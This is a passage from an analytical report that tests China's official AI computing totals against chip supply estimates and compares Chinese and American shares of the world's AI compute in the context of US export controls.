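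The comparison also supports the FP16 reading. World chip shipments had already ruled out ordinary FP32, but not FP8 or sparse FP16. Adding up the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's ranges gives 1.15 to 3.0 million H100e inside China. If the March total were entirely in FP8 or sparse FP16, it would equal only 0.95 million H100e, which is below that range. The total could still include some FP8 figures, however. If they made up a quarter of it, it would equal 1.67 million H100e, which is within the range.

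Any official figure between about 1,140 and 2,980 EFLOPS would have fallen inside the same range, so the test can't confirm the total itself. The two numbers also may not cover the same chips. The supply count includes chips in warehouses and company server rooms that a survey might miss, and owners may also have left smuggled chips out of their reports. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.37 million H100e, less than the official total for December. Either owners report many smuggled chips as ordinary capacity, or the supply count is missing other chips, or the official total is too high.

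### Testing growth in 2025

Growth in the official total is a harder test, because it has to come from new chips. From June to December 2025 the total rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 810,000 H100e, nearly as much as the 904,000 H100e ChinaTalk attributes to all Chinese-made chips to date.

Legal imports can't have contributed much to the increase. Nvidia's H20 sales had stopped in April, and AMD's sales were small. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips for the whole year is equivalent to about 552,000 H100s.

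IDC's count of cards shipped in 2025 is the best starting point for the other Chinese makers. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives that count as 1.65 million for all Chinese makers, including 812,000 from Huawei. The other 838,000 would be worth about 143,000 H100e at 0.17 H100e per chip, ChinaTalk's average for those makers.

The low estimate below assumes that half of the year's Chinese chip output came in the second half, and the high estimate assumes 60%. For smuggling, the estimates use half of ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

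| New supply, July–December 2025 | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 276,000 | 331,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 71,000 | 86,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 156,000 | 240,000 |
| Total | 503,000 | 657,000 |
| Official increase | 811,000 | 811,000 |

New chips thus explain about 60–80% of the official growth, leaving 150,000 to 310,000 H100e unexplained.

### Testing growth in 2026

From December 2025 to September 2026, the official total rose by another 1,002 EFLOPS, or 1.01 million H100e. The supply of new chips had also grown.

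Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. About 750,000 will be 950PRs, inference chips with slower memory that count as 0.5 H100e each. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs, which are using up Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory. The remaining 320,000 will be 950DTs, which Huawei planned for the fourth quarter, too late for this test.

The timing of the 950PR is less clear. Epoch AI says it was in volume production in the first quarter, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that customers received only samples in January and that full-scale shipments would come in the second half. If Huawei delivered half to three-quarters of the year's 950PRs and three-quarters of the 910Cs by September, the total would be 440,000 to 540,000 H100e.

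**Other Chinese makers.** The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES (2026) forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators this year, up 136%. Subtracting Huawei's 1.5 million leaves about 620,000. But the forecast implies only 900,000 for 2025, well below IDC's 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES must be using a narrower definition. Applying its growth rate to IDC's 838,000 non-Huawei cards gives nearly 2 million. Growth that fast is possible, since Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) describes a similar increase at one of the smaller makers. At an average of 0.17 H100e per card, nine months of output at these two annual rates would be between 80,000 and 250,000 H100e, though newer cards are probably faster than that average.

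Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to late October and then stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of Hopper chips at $22,000 to $30,000 each, so those sales would amount to 80,000 to 110,000 chips.

Many of these H200s may not have reached a mainland data centre. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies have each received about 10,000. At $25,000 a chip, the stockpile would cost about $15 billion, six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Unless the 600,000 figure is too high, most of the stored chips must have come from earlier sales or other sellers. If Beijing let them all in, they could add 593 EFLOPS,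 nearly a quarter of the September total. For now, 30,000 to 110,000 H100e is a reasonable range for permitted imports in use.

**Smuggled chips.** Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI has an estimate for 2026. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would have brought in 230,000 to 360,000 H100e in nine months. The true figure could be lower, since US authorities have disrupted several large operations. By late October, the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had also tripled in a year, a sign that buyers wanted more servers than they could get.

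| New supply, January–September 2026 | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 440,000 | 540,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 80,000 | 250,000 |
| Permitted Nvidia chips | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 230,000 | 360,000 |
| Total | 780,000 | 1,260,000 |
| Official increase | 1,013,000 | 1,013,000 |

The official growth for 2026 is therefore plausible, unlike the growth for late 2025, but only if smuggled chips are counted. Without them, the range is 550,000 to 900,000 H100e, and the official increase is too large.

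### What happened in late 2025

Splitting the official growth by quarter shows where the problem lies. The supply column spreads the totals above evenly over their quarters:

| Quarter | Official increase (EFLOPS) | Official increase (H100e) | Estimated new supply (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 266 | 269,000 | 250,000–330,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 536 | 542,000 | 250,000–330,000 |
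| January–March 2026 | 292 | 295,000 | 260,000–420,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 303 | 306,000 | 260,000–420,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 407 | 412,000 | 260,000–420,000 |

Four of the five quarters fit the supply estimates. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is too high by roughly 210,000 to 290,000 H100e, and that quarter also looked doubtful in MIIT's own series. The faster growth in the summer of 2026 fits Tom's Hardware's account of when Huawei began shipping the 950PR in volume.

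Wider statistical coverage is the most likely explanation for most of the excess, though this is an inference. Subtracting the second-half additions from ChinaTalk's 1.82 million leaves about 1.2 to 1.3 million H100e in China in June 2025. MIIT's total for that date equals 0.8 million, or 60–70% of those chips. That share was 88% in December and between 85% and 100% in September 2026. It rose once and then stayed roughly level, as it would if officials had started counting a group of existing owners or facilities in late 2025.

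Delayed registration would produce much the same pattern. An owner might receive chips in spring, start them up in autumn and report them at the end of the year. Nvidia's last large H20 sales before the April ban illustrate how large the effect could be. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts these sales at $4.6 billion, or about 400,000 chips at the prices it uses. Those chips amount to only 60,000 H100e, so registering them late could explain between a fifth and just under a third of the excess. The rest would have to come from other chips that owners had bought but not yet reported.

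A change in precision could account for the jump, since counting China's H20s at their FP8 speed instead of FP16 would have raised the total by about 220 EFLOPS. However, MIIT labelled its March and June 2026 totals as FP16. Huawei's main product in 2025, the 910C, also lacks native FP8, so owners had little opportunity to report FP8 speeds for the newest domestic chips. They have more opportunity in 2026. If owners reported every 950PR delivered by September at its FP8 speed, the total would be 190 to 280 EFLOPS too high.

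The supply estimates are probably also too low, but that doesn't explain why one quarter stands out. IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped to China in 2025. Only about 500,000 of them could have been H20s, if ChinaTalk's total is right and Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024. Many of the rest were presumably lower-grade or workstation cards, which Epoch AI leaves out of its sales counts. Even if the remaining 1.7 million were as fast as an H20, they would add 250,000 H100e over the year, or about 60,000 a quarter. That would raise supply in every quarter but still leave the last one well short.

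The omission could become more serious. RTTNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that the three companies have ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference, but may receive only 5–10% of them. Commercial deliveries won't begin until the first quarter of 2027. Anyone who repeats the growth test next year will have to include these cards if Chinese owners report them as AI capacity.

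## Comparing China with the United States

Published estimates of China's share of the world's computing power range from about 5% to 33%. CAICT's 2022 white paper gave the highest estimate, with the United States at 34% and China at 33% of all computing in 2021. For AI supercomputers in March 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

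In its latest figures, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The figures come from a database of chip imports that Epoch AI launched in October 2026, and they draw on customs records and data on domestic production.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Unit | United States | China |
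|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 2021 | All computing, including ordinary servers | EFLOPS, converted to FP32 | 34% | 33% |
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | AI supercomputers found in public sources, by location | 16-bit FLOPS | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | AI chips, by owner | H100e | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | AI chips that Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented ones | H100e | – | 14% |
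| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to mid-2026 | AI chips, by country of destination | Computing power | 72% | about 10% |

ChinaTalk puts China's share at "about an eighth", but 2.8 million H100e out of a world total of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

### Definitions and dates

CAICT's 2021 figures are too old for a comparison today. China's 202 EFLOPS and 33% share imply about 610 EFLOPS worldwide, and nearly half of China's total came from ordinary servers. By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, or 19,800 EFLOPS in dense FP16. Even if converting CAICT's world total to a 16-bit format doubles it, the result is only 6% of the 2025 total. China may have been close to parity with the United States in 2021, but almost all of today's capacity has been added since then.

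The 15% and 5% figures are only nine months apart, though the American share did grow in that time. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's import data, the United States received 60–63% of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI also says the Chinese-owned share has fallen over time.

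But definitions alone can produce a gap of this size at a single date. Epoch AI's 5% covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that mainland customers bought legally. The following table adds the missing groups one at a time, using Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's figures for the other two:

| What counts as Chinese at the end of 2025 | H100e (million) | Share of world total |
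|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought legally | about 1.0 | 5% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese makers | 1.2 | 6% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.9 | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.9 | 14% |

The smuggled and rented groups don't overlap, because Epoch AI counts chips as smuggled only if someone physically moved them into China. Neither group changes the world total, since the chips' makers have already counted them as sold.

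On the same date, China's share is nearly three times as large under the widest definition as under the narrowest. The fall from 15% to 5% is therefore not evidence that China lost two-thirds of its share during 2025.

### Located, owned or usable

A country's share of AI computing capacity can mean the share located there, the share its companies own, or the share its companies can use. For example, Oracle owns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance. This cluster counts toward the American share by ownership and the Chinese share by use, but toward neither country's share by location.

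Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The import data give a similar figure, 72%, for the United States, but this counts chips located in the country, whoever owns them. The five companies have many data centres abroad, and the United States also contains chips that belong to CoreWeave, xAI and others. Since CoreWeave and xAI are also American, American companies as a whole must own more than 71%.

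Ownership figures are also a poor guide to which developers benefit. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use. Analysts estimating what Beijing could requisition in a crisis need the figure for chips located in China. The figure for chips used by Chinese laboratories, wherever they are located, is better for estimating what those laboratories could train next year.

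Use is also the hardest of the three to measure and the quickest to change. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in its April count. They make up a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. Between January and October, sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100e.

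ChinaTalk's numbers are hard to reconcile with the official ones. If the 1.2 million H100e of rented chips is a fifth of the supply, the total is 6 million, with 4.8 million inside China. MIIT's total for September converts to 2.62 million. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would close about a quarter of the gap. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative, and its figure for rented chips is probably safer to use than the total it implies.

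On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Existing providers have ninety days to get a licence. If the department enforces the rule, China's usable share of computing power could fall within months, even if no chips move or change owners. The rule doesn't yet apply to data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent chips there.

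### The coverage test behind the 15%

The 75% and 15% shares reflect the real distribution only if Pilz and colleagues found about the same fraction of systems in each country. They estimate 10–20% coverage both for China and for elsewhere, but they measured it differently in each case.

Pilz and colleagues measured their coverage of China against IDC's national total, which was about 417 EFLOPS for 2023 and 725 for 2024. Coverage of 10–20% therefore means that they had found between 73 and 145 EFLOPS by the end of 2024. They measured their global coverage against chip production and company holdings, and had found about 10% of the performance of all AI chips produced until 2025 and about 15% of what the largest companies held.

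To correct a country's share for unequal coverage, an assessor divides its part of the dataset by its coverage and then recalculates the percentages. Suppose Chinese coverage was half that of every other country. China's 15 points then stand for 30:

30 ÷ (75 + 30 + 10) ≈ 26%

| Chinese coverage compared with coverage elsewhere | United States | China | US capacity as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
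| Half | 65% | 26% | 2.5 |
| Equal | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Double | 81% | 8% | 10 |

All three rows are consistent with the team's range for coverage, because coverage could have been 10% in China and 20% in the United States, or the reverse.

Newer estimates of the world's chip stock help choose between them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the 20 million H100e of December 2025 would have been about 7.7 million a year earlier, or 7,600 EFLOPS. A tenth of this gives 760 EFLOPS for the whole dataset, and China's 15% share of the dataset is 114 EFLOPS.

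If IDC's figure of 725 EFLOPS for China is right, the 114 EFLOPS counted there covers 16% of the country's capacity, compared with 10% coverage for the world. China's real share of world capacity would then have been 725 ÷ 7,600, or a little under 10%, and the published 15% would be too high.

However, IDC may have undercounted substantially. MIIT's mid-2025 total was only 60–70% of supply estimates for chips in China. If IDC's 2024 total was equally incomplete, the actual total was 1,040–1,210 EFLOPS. Chinese coverage would then have been 9–11%, the same as global coverage, and China's share would have been 14–16%.

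The 15% is therefore about right if the supply estimates are accurate, but too high by half if IDC is correct. The 26% in the table doesn't look likely in either case.

### What American companies leave out

The United States has no official national total for computing capacity. Researchers have to work it out from company accounts, customs data and analysts' estimates, without even a flawed government count to check the result against.

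The largest gap in the data is Google. Pilz and colleagues could account for less than 4% of its TPUs, the chips it designs for itself, because Google uses them internally and rarely says where they are. Epoch AI now estimates that Google has more computing capacity than any other owner, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total. TPUs provide almost 4 million of that. Several other large owners had disclosed no systems that the team could add to the dataset.

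The effect on China's share is modest. Suppose TPUs made up a fifth of the world's computing power in early 2025, as they did at the end of the year, and the dataset included 4% of them. If the dataset covered 10% of computing power overall, it must have covered 11.5% of the power from other chips. If it also covered 11.5% of China's computing power, China's share would fall from 15% to 13%.

American announcements, like Chinese ones, can be vague about chips and describe systems that may never be built. Epoch AI's dataset lists a planned Microsoft site near Atlanta, for OpenAI, with 300,000 Nvidia B200s. Epoch's researchers calculated that number from an announced 700 MW and assumed the chip model. On their assumption, the site would have about 675 EFLOPS in dense FP16. If it used H100s at Colossus's 1.5 kW each, the same power would run about 467,000 chips and provide about 460 EFLOPS.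 The dataset also includes an Oracle system with 131,072 B200s, which Epoch notes may never be built.

Gaps in the American data are easier to fill from outside, mostly because the companies selling the chips are publicly listed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia figures, which are based on Nvidia's reported revenue and statements about shipments, and the least in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. No comparable accounts exist for Huawei.

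### Which figures are less certain

Estimates of China's computing capacity are proportionally more uncertain than those for the United States. ChinaTalk puts the chips inside China at 1.15 to 3.0 million H100e, a range whose high end is 2.6 times its low end. For most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the high end is about twice the low end, and errors for different chips should partly cancel out in a total.

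The American figure is at least as uncertain as the Chinese one when measured in chips, because it is so much larger. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a width of 1.4 million, compared with a width of 1.85 million for all the chips in China.

Outside counts of China's AI computing capacity are probably too low, because they tend to leave out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, and workstation cards. In the notes to a chart of AI clusters, the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the Chinese data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. It omits China from the accompanying chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The caution is sensible, but American totals from the same kind of dataset are also lower bounds.

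Official Chinese totals can be too high if they use 8-bit speeds or include unfinished data halls, and too low if they omit unreported smuggled chips. American figures based on sales are more likely to overstate the computing capacity in use, because they count chips as soon as the maker delivers them.

The United States clearly has more AI computing capacity than China. If it had 72% of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 14.4 million, it had between 5 and 13 times as much as China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. That fits the ownership data, in which Chinese companies have 5% and American companies more than 71%, but those data exclude smuggled chips.

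### From an official total to a share of the world

A comparison for late 2026 needs a more recent world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock above 15 million H100e, and the ownership data imply 20 million for the end of 2025. If growth has continued at 2.6-fold a year, the total was about 32 million in June 2026 and 41 million at the end of September.

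Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, implies a higher world total. The more than 60 large sites on Epoch AI's list had 12 million H100e in July, about 27% of the world's deployed computing power, which puts the total at about 44 million. Some of those sites were still under construction, so this total is too high if the 12 million includes unfinished buildings.

Growth on this scale is believable. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is three-quarters of MIIT's total for all of China.

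If MIIT's figure of 2,592 EFLOPS for September refers to dense FP16, it equals 2.62 million H100e. The table compares it with the world total of chips sold by the end of September and by the end of June. The June total is a better match for an official count of installed machines if installation takes about three months.

| Reading of the 2,592 EFLOPS | H100e (million) | Share of 41 million | Share of 32 million |
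|---|---|---|---|
| All dense FP16 | 2.62 | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| A quarter in FP8 or sparse FP16 | 2.29 | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| All in FP8 or sparse FP16 | 1.31 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| All dense FP16, plus 1.2 million rented abroad | 3.82 | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| A quarter in FP8 or sparse FP16, plus rented chips | 3.49 | 8.5% | 10.9% |
| All in FP8 or sparse FP16, plus rented chips | 2.51 | 6.1% | 7.8% |

The two rows in which the whole total is in FP8 or sparse FP16 are unlikely, since MIIT labelled its March and June totals FP16, and the March total would imply fewer chips than China is known to have obtained. The third row is still useful because it shows the result of comparing a Chinese 16-bit total with American 8-bit speeds without noticing the difference.

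Without those two rows, China's share lies between about 6% and 12%. Rented chips and installation time each affect the share more than the uncertainty over whether a quarter of the total is in FP8. The most useful figure China could disclose for this comparison might therefore be how many chips its companies rent, which no ministry counts.

### Whether China already has enough

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2026 that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. He said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips and, with cheap energy, could simply connect four or ten times as many weaker chips. The argument deserves an answer even though Huang has a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips that export controls keep out of China, and the controls look pointless if China doesn't need those chips.

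ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rejects the 60% figure as a measure of AI computing capacity because it counts mainstream chips, which run washing machines and car engines and can't train a language model. ChinaTalk estimates that only about a million of the chips China makes are relevant to AI.

The idea of connecting many weaker chips is harder to dismiss, and national totals partly support it. MIIT's September total is more than twice the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk compares with Anthropic's use at the end of 2025. Huang is right if "enough" means that the chips in China have more combined computing capacity than a single leading American laboratory had a year ago.

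ChinaTalk replies by comparing two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest kind in a few large data centres. The other has 7 million chips, including only 50,000 of the newest, scattered over several sites. ChinaTalk expects only the first to be able to train and serve the next generation of models, because the newest chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, their memory is faster, and using fewer chips means exchanging less data over a slow network.

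China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022 but under 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

The memory argument is weaker than ChinaTalk makes it. Huawei's Ascend 910C reads 3.2 terabytes a second and Nvidia's B200 reads 8. But Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give 16-bit speeds of 754 and 2,250 TFLOPS for the two chips:

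Ascend 910C: 3,200 GB/s ÷ 754 TFLOPS ≈ 4.2 GB/s per TFLOPS

B200: 8,000 GB/s ÷ 2,250 TFLOPS ≈ 3.6 GB/s per TFLOPS

A fleet of Ascend 910Cs would have slightly more memory bandwidth than a fleet of B200s with the same total FLOPS. The main difficulty is that it takes three 910Cs to match one B200, and those three chips have to communicate with each other.

Some of ChinaTalk's other numbers may also be unreliable. It lists the B200 at 10 PFLOPS in dense FP8, about twice what the chip's 16-bit speed implies, so this is probably a sparse figure. It also rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, although the 910C's specified speed is five times as high. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Software and reliability may explain a low rating, but ChinaTalk gives no measurement to support it.

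An index that Epoch AI published in November 2026 is better evidence for that conclusion. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent with a very long context, accounting for memory, links between chips and low-precision formats. As *ixbt.com* reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s by this measure. Nvidia's Blackwell generation has about 50% of the world's peak performance but 73% of the world's capacity for such work.

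All other chips together have the remaining 50% of the peak and only 27% of the capacity. If China's chips resemble the average of that group, its 6.4% of peak performance shrinks:

6.4% × 27 ÷ 50 ≈ 3.5%

This comparison is only a rough guide, because China has some smuggled Blackwells and because the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput that the index predicts in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3. The direction of the difference is still clear, and a FLOPS total doesn't show it.

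The concentration of capacity at individual sites also matters. Liang reports that only three of the 60-odd largest sites are in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 81,000 H100e, which Epoch AI estimates is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has close to 1.2 million H100e, equal to 44% of MIIT's total for all of China.

Chinese laboratories also act as if weaker chips are only a partial substitute for stronger ones. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips. The laboratories could have got Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. The other chips available in China were evidently not enough for what those laboratories wanted to do, though they might have managed without Blackwells at higher cost.

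### A cap that depends on the definition

In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed keeping China's total AI computing power below 10% of America's. The proposal also considered memory and network bandwidth, according to ChinaTalk. On FLOPS alone, whether China is already over the limit depends on which figures an official picks:

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
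|---|---|
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (5% ÷ 71%) | 7% |
| MIIT's September total, against 72% of 41 million H100e | 9% |
| The same, against 72% of 32 million | 11% |
| MIIT's total plus rented chips, against 72% of 41 million | 13% |
| Chips by destination since 2022 (10% ÷ 72%) | 14% |

Two of the five rows are below the limit and three are above it. An exporter defending a sale and an opponent attacking it could both cite Epoch AI correctly, using the first and last rows respectively.

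Moolenaar has since moved away from a national total. The SCALE Act, a later bill, would allow exports of chips that perform up to 10% better than the best China can make at scale. If the 910C is the benchmark and 16-bit speed the measure, the limit is about 830 TFLOPS. The H200, at nearly 1,000, would exceed it, although the Commerce Department's current rule lets exporters apply to sell that chip. Officials would have to agree on what "at scale" means and how many working chips Huawei produces, but they would not need to know China's total computing capacity.
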